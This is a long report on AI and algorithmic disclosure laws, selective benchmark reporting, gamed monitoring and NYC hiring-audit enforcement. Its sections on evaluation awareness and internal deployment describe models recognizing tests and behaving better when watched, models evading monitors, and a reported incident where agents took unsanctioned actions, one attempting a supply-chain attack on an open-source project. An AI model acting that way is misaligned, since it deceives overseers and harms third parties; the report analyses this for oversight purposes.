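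On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Bernal thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than political speech. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on November 18 but had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law remains in force. The appeal concerns only a temporary block, so its outcome will not settle the constitutional questions.

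California's lawyers say the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI replies that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. The statements companies have posted so far make this fear look exaggerated, because a rival learns nothing from the words "publicly available data".

But consumers learn nothing from those general descriptions either. California also defends the law as a way for people to compare AI systems and trace the source of their biases, which would take more detail. A law that requires less is easier to defend in court but harder to justify as policy. One of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, raised the opposite concern by asking where the state's power to demand information would end.

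### Three gaps between disclosure and conduct

Shen and colleagues attribute the weakness of these disclosures to three gaps. The first is between what a law is meant to achieve and the information it requires. An illustrator may want to know whether a company trained on her drawings. Under AB 2013, she can learn only whether the datasets include any copyrighted work, which is almost certain for a large model. She would need a way to submit a drawing and find out whether it was used, which no current law provides. An auditor checking whether the data represents the population needs the whole dataset or a random sample of it. Even then, a developer can correct for skewed data during training, so the data alone would not show whether the finished model is biased.

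California's legislature widened this gap when it amended the bill. After industry objected, it changed "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary" and let developers give the amount of data as a range. It also narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill because employers might use AI to judge workers and job applicants, but the law would not cover a conventional, non-generative tool that scores them.

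The second gap is in enforcement. California's AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. The attorney general can probably sue under the state's unfair-competition law, for up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if they lost money because of the nondisclosure itself, and they cannot collect penalties. Under the EU AI Act, fines for breaking transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

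A frank disclosure could help copyright owners bring much larger claims. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is equal to 600,000 penalties of $2,500. A court might count many violations, but a company with something to hide could still reasonably choose to risk the penalty rather than disclose. Honest companies therefore face more risk than dishonest ones, which is the opposite of how a disclosure law should work.

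California's Department of Justice has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law. That could help it find companies that post nothing, but false statements are harder to catch. A model can learn from a book without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract the text is weak evidence that the book wasn't in the training data. Researchers have also shown that a model can reproduce word for word a passage that was not in its training data. Outsiders who can only question the model may therefore wrongly conclude that a text was or wasn't used in training.

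Food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, are a discouraging precedent. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet the FDA and the Department of Agriculture both stopped checking labels by random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI disclosures are harder to check than food labels, because nobody can yet test a trained model the way a laboratory measures vitamins.

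The third gap is between accurate information and better conduct. A buyer who objects to copyrighted training data may find that every good model uses it. Companies can also protect themselves by declaring too much. After US law began to require labels for sesame, an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because a company risks less by declaring sesame than by leaving it out. Similarly, the statement that training data "may include copyrighted material" is true whatever the data contains, so it protects the company without informing anyone.

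The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider once praised restaurant grades, but they think mandated disclosure generally fails. They argue that the process often breaks down between lawmakers choosing the facts and readers using them, and that every new disclosure competes for attention with all the earlier ones. American home buyers, for instance, may face dozens of loan forms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would largely abandon such mandates and rely more on advice from people who understand the subject.

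Their critique applies to AB 2013 as its supporters presented it, since a legislative committee argued that Californians needed the information to make informed purchases. It applies less when specialists read the documents for the public, as Johnston did by checking Anthropic's disclosure against the statute, a system card and court revelations. But even specialists cannot recover facts that a company left out. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries, and publishing them in a standard format on a single website. They also recommend making one well-funded agency responsible for enforcement. The EU already provides a template for its training-data summaries.

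### Publishing the best of many test results

A company can mislead readers even if every number it publishes is accurate. On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few large developers tested many private versions of their models there and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the lead-up to releasing Llama 4.

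A company that enters many versions of a model and publishes only the best score can gain from luck alone. Suppose a model's measured score varies around its true level with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company enters 27 equally good versions, the best score will on average be about 20 points too high. A rival that enters one version has no such advantage. In practice the versions differ in quality, so some of the top version's lead will be real, but a reader who sees only one score can't tell how much.

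The leaderboard's operators disputed the study's conclusions, arguing that any developer could test models before release. They had already announced tighter rules that April, after Meta promoted the score of a Llama 4 version that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. Rules for one leaderboard don't prevent a developer from choosing which of many other tests to include in a system card.

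Later in 2025, Wan and colleagues found that developers published many test results but often too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may score well from memory. To interpret a published score, readers need to know about this overlap and how many versions and tests the company tried.

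### Models at work inside the company

Developers use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for later models, sometimes before the public can use them. A faulty or compromised model used this way could insert weaknesses into the company's software or spoil the training of its successor, and customers would not see it happen.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every quarter. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to describe how they use a model, including in developing other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither the law nor the code specifies what information about internal use the reports must contain. California's summaries are exempt from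 public records requests, so the public sees only what companies volunteer.

Companies have volunteered some striking facts. OpenAI has written that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Anthropic reported that staff using its Mythos Preview model became four times as productive on average. Such statements reveal that the models are important inside the company, but they are also good advertising. Charnock and colleagues would ask less flattering questions:

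- how long the models work without a person steering them
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- whether the company has tried to make a model fool its own monitoring

Anthropic has let one outsider test safeguards of this kind. David Rein of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A written summary from Anthropic would probably not have revealed them, because the company didn't know about them.

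### The companies' case for withholding

Developers spend heavily on finding, cleaning and combining data, and a rival that learns which datasets worked could copy the result more cheaply. Goodwin compares the choice of data to a secret recipe. AB 2013 has no explicit exemption for trade secrets, as Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* notes, but SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish.

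The security argument for withholding information is stronger for some facts than for others. A thief could use a description of how a company guards its weights, and a model that had learned how its monitors work might evade them. Detailed results from tests on biological weapons could help someone build one. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reveals it has shifted much of its computing power to internal research, competitors may feel they have to speed up their own.

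These are good reasons to keep some details from the public, but not from everyone. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality. Companies could also publish some facts after a delay, once rivals can no longer gain much from them. These measures would protect secrets while letting people outside the company judge its conduct, provided the regulator had staff who could understand the details.

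Protecting trade secrets is also a poor explanation for an omission when competitors publish the same kind of fact. Meta gave the size of Llama 3's training data, and OpenAI described the size of its own as "trillions", so Anthropic would have lost little by doing the same. IBM scored 95 on the Transparency Index, which shows that a company can disclose far more than its competitors and stay in business. But IBM doesn't build the most capable models, so its secrets may be worth less to a rival than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

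## How records and tests are gamed

A company can publish everything a law requires and still mislead readers by improving its record without improving its conduct. Some surgeons improved their report cards by turning away the sickest patients, and a developer gets a similar benefit by entering 27 versions of a model on a leaderboard. Other organizations behave well only while someone is checking, or loosen the standards that outsiders will hold them to. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that does not arise with restaurants or water suppliers.

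### Why rewarding one task can harm another

The standard explanation of gaming comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill the basic skills on the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The paper's model shows that the critics can be right, and that a flat salary can be the better contract even if good measures of performance exist and teachers respond strongly to money.

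The same thing could happen in an AI company. Suppose a safety team has 40 hours a week to divide between running the tests that appear in a system card and looking for dangers that no test covers yet. On either task, the first 20 hours add 10 points of safety and the next 20 add only 4, because the team does the most useful work first. If the team divides its time equally, it adds 20 points, of which outsiders see 10. If managers care only about the published tests, the team spends all 40 hours on them and adds 14 points, all of which outsiders see. The visible gain is then 40% larger than under the equal split, although the total gain is 30% smaller.

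This example assumes that the two tasks compete for the same hours. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the text of his Nobel lecture, Holmström (2018) explains that an employer can reward each task separately if the tasks don't compete. If they compete completely and nobody can measure one of them, it is best to reward neither. The 1991 paper also suggests giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A developer could divide its safety work between two teams in this way, but managers would still decide how many people each team gets, and only one team would have results to show.

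The argument doesn't prove that disclosure makes things worse overall. Without a law, the 40 hours might have gone to new product features, in which case spending them all on published tests would be an improvement.

Rewards can also produce work that has no value. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, some branch managers met tight sales goals by opening accounts without their customers' knowledge. Holmström cites an estimate that these accounts earned the bank $2.6 million, while the penalties came to $185 million. He also suspects that BP's push for measurable success in oil exploration contributed to its spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Repairing a backup system slightly late seems to carry little risk, so the repair is easy to put off under pressure. Much AI safety work is easy to put off for the same reason, because skipping a check usually does no visible harm.

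### Behaving well while someone checks

To detect organizations that behave well only when monitored, researchers need a second measurement that covers the times when the official monitor is off. Satellites provide one for air pollution. Many American monitors for airborne particles run only one day in six to save money, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used NASA satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate particle levels around 1,193 of these monitors on monitored and unmonitored days.

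Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Weather is an unlikely explanation because it doesn't follow a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap near monitors that ran every day, or near monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Near 490 sites that closed, the gap disappeared after the closure because pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have run, so the monitors had reduced pollution only on one day in six.

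The gap was small on average, at 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when local pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and vanished when pollution was far below it. Counties with high pollution had the most at stake, because the EPA judges whole counties, and those that fail face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. They were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking people to drive less and save energy on monitored days, although Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings.

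More frequent checks seem to reduce gaming. At sites that monitored air quality one day in three, pollution differed by less than 0.3% between monitored and unmonitored days, which could have been due to chance, though Zou found signs of gaming at some of those sites too. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six.

A pollution monitor can also fail to run on a day when it should. Mu, Rubin and Zou found in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days when officials had issued a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

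Hospital inspections are harder to prepare for. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

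Patients admitted to hospitals during inspection weeks were similar to those admitted in other weeks, but 7.03% of them died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), which would mean roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted during inspections. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks.

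Unlike the pollution gap, this doesn't look like an attempt to improve a score, because infection rates and most of the other things inspectors look at did not change significantly. The researchers suspect that staff were more alert. That would make this a better example of the observer effect than any result from the Hawthorne factory. *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article by Miller, reports that the benefit faded soon after the inspectors left. The inspections may have saved lives, but the inspectors saw better care than the hospitals usually gave.

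AI developers know when a model's safety tests will take place and usually run the tests themselves, so they are more like the counties than the hospitals. A regulator that wanted to observe a developer's normal practices would have to inspect without notice or collect evidence continuously.

### Automatic monitoring in China

For years, Chinese city officials reported their own cities' air quality. The central government judged city leaders partly on those reports, which gave those leaders a reason to make the air look clean. As part of a "war on pollution" that began in 2013, the government installed automatic monitoring stations that collected data continuously. Economists used news reports to find the exact date of the change in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

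Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after that date at 654 stations. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result and found no matching jump in satellite measurements across the full sample, so the earlier reports must have been too low. People acted on the better information, with online searches rising by 200% for face masks and 28% for air filters.

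Some officials then sprayed water near the automatic stations' sensors to influence the readings, and local officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016, the central government transferred the stations from the cities to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself.

Cities responded by giving the firms other work, according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026). The probability that a city had awarded a contract to its own monitor rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such a contract, the stations' air quality readings improved but satellite readings did not, and officials took less action against polluters near the stations. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. By the researchers' rough estimate, this collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's gains in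 the cities involved. Cities chose when to sign the contracts, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason why only the ground readings would improve.

Automation therefore stopped officials from writing down false numbers, but they still wanted them. An automatic test log at an AI company would similarly prevent staff from choosing what to record, which some police officers could do with their cameras, but someone would still have to choose the tests and maintain the log. An outside auditor might also go easy on a developer that could hire it for other work. Regulators could ban auditors from doing such work, but Fisman and colleagues speculate that a similar ban in China might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the stations. Few organizations can test the most capable models, so a shortage of willing auditors would be a real drawback.

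### Changing the promise

A developer can also change the document outsiders use to judge its conduct without changing the conduct itself. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how much of such a change a reader could learn from the developer's explanation.

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Zhu collected 43 versions of them. Seven of the developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, meaning any statement that the company will, should or may do something. A change to a commitment counted as material if it altered one of six things:

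- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what happens as a result

Zhu then read whatever the developer had published to explain the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. A change counted as announced if a reader would learn from the explanation that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It counted as partly announced if the explanation mentioned the commitment or its general subject but not the direction or substance of the change. All other changes counted as silent. The table gives examples of each.

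| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Do not release" models above the high-risk threshold | "Deploy with mitigations" | Stated the change (announced) |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence" (partly announced) |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold of AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Described its definitions as "sharpened" (partly announced) |
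| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No mention (silent) |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the explanation fails to identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

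lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

These figures cover the eight revisions that developers publicly explained. Zhu excluded four framework revisions that xAI published without an explanation. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%.

Anthropic's biggest revision in the study was from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company explained at length why it was loosening commitments to act alone, but did not mention that it was also dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Of the 86 material changes in that revision, 58 were silent under the strict reading.

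Zhu found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That count includes commitments that became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. The 75% figure overstates the decline because it leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes.

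Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. Under the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the general subject of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but they were less likely to make clear what had changed when it was a weakening. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything. The people who write these explanations may be more eager to describe what they have added.

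The exact percentages deserve some caution because Zhu is the only author and no other person independently coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass through all 710 commitments, and the later reliability checks also used Claude models. This is a possible source of bias, since Anthropic makes Claude and the study covers Anthropic's frameworks. Two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but agreement on whether a company had announced them fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

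The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgments. It was 53% until Zhu reexamined the disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partly announced, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate falls further, to 49%, if one announced change in a section of a framework is enough to count the whole section as announced. The conclusion that developers leave a large share of their changes unexplained is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure. Zhu also had no comparable figures from other regulated industries. In addition, a company that weakens a promise may still do what it originally promised.

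California's SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but the justifications have not obviously become more informative. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five since. These are too few revisions to show whether the law had any effect. A company can comply by giving general reasons, without identifying each promise it changed. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies are expected to provide a changelog describing how and why a framework changed, but they can also write this in general terms.

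Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, would do much of this with little effort. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the move to version 3.0. Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the written explanations did not identify two of them. However, a redline doesn't show which edits matter, so a company could hide an important one among dozens of small corrections.

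Readers can make their own redlines when they have the old text, which they often do. But developers had replaced nine files without adding a new version label, and two of those replacements contained material changes. The Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published because of SB 53 has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has removed the first three from its website, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. Requiring developers to keep every version online would solve this at almost no cost.

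### When the model recognizes the test

Volkswagen engineers programmed cars to pollute less during official emissions tests. An AI model can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

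*EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a way to measure how well models detect tests, explains that this ability can skew test results in either direction. A model that detects a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognize a test and in 2% when it does. If it recognizes a fifth of the tests, its published rate will be 8.4%:

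(0.2 × 2%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 8.4%

If the next version recognizes 70% of the tests but is otherwise identical, the published rate will fall to 4.4%:

(0.7 × 2%) + (0.3 × 10%) = 4.4%

The rate has almost halved, and every number in the system card is accurate, but customers will still see harmful behavior 10% of the time.

Researchers have not settled how much real models resemble this example. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that several studies have linked a model's unprompted remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores. Yet *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on behavior. Both findings could be true, because the prompts that look most like tests may also be the most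 blatantly harmful, and a model would refuse many of those anyway. But researchers have changed how often models comply with harmful requests by altering the models' internal representations of being tested, so recognizing a test probably does affect behavior in some cases.

A model's response to a test may also depend on what it takes the test to be for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes a model that suspects it is being tested on following formatting instructions from one that suspects it is being tested on safety. A model's overall rate of noticing tests can change while its rate of noticing safety tests stays the same. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 publicly downloadable models, similarly concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

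In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced the problem of interpreting test behavior. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behavior. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

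In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted this supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they use).

A model that made such an attack because it mistook a real project for part of a simulation might be less dangerous in ordinary use than the test suggests, while one that recognized the project as real might be just as dangerous as it suggests. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the number of attacks alone.

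A more informative system card would report how often the model remarked on being tested and give separate results for the runs in which it did not. That would still miss cases where the model recognized a test but didn't mention it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended, because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Publishing such a refusal is more useful to readers than publishing a good score that nobody can interpret.

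Evidence from ordinary use could help settle the matter, as satellite data did for air pollution. But AI developers hold most of that evidence, in their records of what models do for customers. SB 53's incident reports cover only the small part that meets the law's narrow definitions.

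## Employers under New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures on how their hiring software treats applicants of different sexes and races, and is meant to produce evidence from ordinary use. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded, reports that the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms when enforcement began in July 2023. The law therefore offers the longest record of how organizations that use AI respond to a duty to disclose.

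### What an employer has to do

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or rank people, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias. The employer must have the tool audited again every year to keep using it.

The employer then posts a summary of the results in the jobs section of its website. It must also notify applicants at least 10 business days before using the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The notice describes the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses and tells applicants how to ask for an alternative. The employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

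Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts a year could cost up to $547,500. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

According to Wright and colleagues, the theory behind the law is that applicants can avoid employers whose tools look biased, which gives employers and software vendors a reason to make the tools fairer. Avoiding employers is hard for someone who needs a job. An applicant who does find an audit also has no figures on human recruiters' bias to compare it with, because no law requires employers to publish them.

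### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares a group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Under the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. The tool would have had to advance 240 women to reach 0.80.

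An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, because the law doesn't require a ratio of at least 0.80. The employer could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

Some tools score applicants and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The auditor will report a ratio of 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

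### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to applicants from 13, or 3%.

The researchers called the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The employer might not use such a tool, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have emailed its notices to applicants. It might also never have heard of the law, or have seen the results of its audit and decided to keep them private. Only some of these employers would be breaking the law, and an outsider could not identify them from their websites, so the researchers did not conclude that 95% of the employers were breaking it.

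Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two companies rent the same résumé-scoring software. If one gives the score 51% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 49%, it needs an audit, but if the other weighs them equally, it doesn't need one, provided the score can't overrule the recruiter. Applicants have no way to find out how either company weighs the score.

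An employer could respond to this definition by giving its recruiters more say, which would change how it hires but not necessarily make hiring fairer. Or it could simply describe the score as one factor among several and hire as before. The law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's decision that its tool falls outside the rules.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues also found few audits in a longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking on the websites of employers, vendors and auditors, and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated features. Many of those features only organize applications, and not every company hires in New York, so the difference doesn't measure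 how many companies violate the law. Still, it is hard to believe that so few large employers use a tool the law was meant to cover.

Employers have a financial reason to stay silent. An audit with a ratio of 0.67 could attract a federal regulator or a lawyer for rejected applicants, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. As with California's training-data law, disclosing can therefore carry more legal risk than staying silent.

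That risk is also one of the law's possible benefits. OnLabor, a labor-law blog, suggests that the audits could supply evidence for discrimination lawsuits, which are otherwise difficult to bring because outsiders can't see how an algorithm works. The blog draws on an argument by Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, that rules of this kind can produce useful documentation even if companies don't fully comply. But employers have more reason not to post an audit when it would help a plaintiff.

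### What the published audits measure

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports that 31 organizations had posted by early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80, so employers did publish some unfavorable results.

This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the impact ratios in their sample were above 0.80, because one report contains many ratios. That earlier sample had 386 ratios in 13 reports, or about 30 each. The 4% at or below 0.80 would be about 15 ratios, slightly more than one per report on average.

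Gerchick and colleagues found low ratios only in comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants fared less than four-fifths as well as white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern. A low ratio does not by itself establish discrimination, especially in a small group, where a few applicants can change the ratio greatly.

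More fundamentally, an audit on an employer's website may contain little or no data about that employer's applicants. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and the law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Those employers may set different passing scores or attract different applicants, so the pooled result could look fair even if one of them rejects Black applicants far more often than white ones.

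If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. In some cases the test data had no apparent connection to how the tool worked. One audit used random numbers as the scores of imaginary applicants. Random scores will tend to be similar across groups, however biased the real tool is.

Applicants often decline to give their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. This affected 83% of the audits, and in several of them more applicants were missing from the calculation than included in it. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter by assuming that all of them belonged to one group:

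lowest possible rate = known selections ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

highest possible rate = (known selections + missing applicants) ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the women's rate would be 95 ÷ 150, or 63%, which is higher than the men's 50%.

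On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.80, though Gerchick and colleagues do not expect all the missing applicants to come from one group in practice. If the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share would fall to 28%. This range is still too wide to tell from many of the published ratios whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule.

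The audits also leave out much that an applicant might care about. The law covers sex and race but not age or disability. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so figures for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants are often missing. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't tell which jobs the tool was for.

The law's impact ratio compares each group with the most successful one, so it cannot exceed 1 if calculated correctly. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

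Companies have nevertheless described the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the published version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" various standards, even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit from that firm in which a tool failed. The law sets no standard to pass, so a pass is the auditor's own judgment, which a reader could easily mistake for the city's approval.

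### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly deals with matters such as unpaid wages and deceptive sales. Mayuga (2025), who then led the department, told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. Mayuga said the department had not received many complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

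In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints to find violations and received two about automated hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

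The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

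Applicants probably file so few complaints because they seldom know they have anything to complain about. An employer that breaks the law by giving no notice also keeps applicants from learning that it used a tool. Even an applicant who suspects that an employer used one can't tell whether it falls within the city's definition. Misdirected calls can't be the main reason for so few complaints. If three out of four complaints were misdirected, the two that arrived would imply only about eight attempts in two years.

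The same department has enforced other laws aggressively. Its largest worker-protection settlement, $38.9 million from Starbucks, came under a law on work schedules. A law that depends on complaints works much better when the people it protects can observe the violation. Employees can see when a manager changes their shifts, but a rejected applicant usually sees only a form letter.

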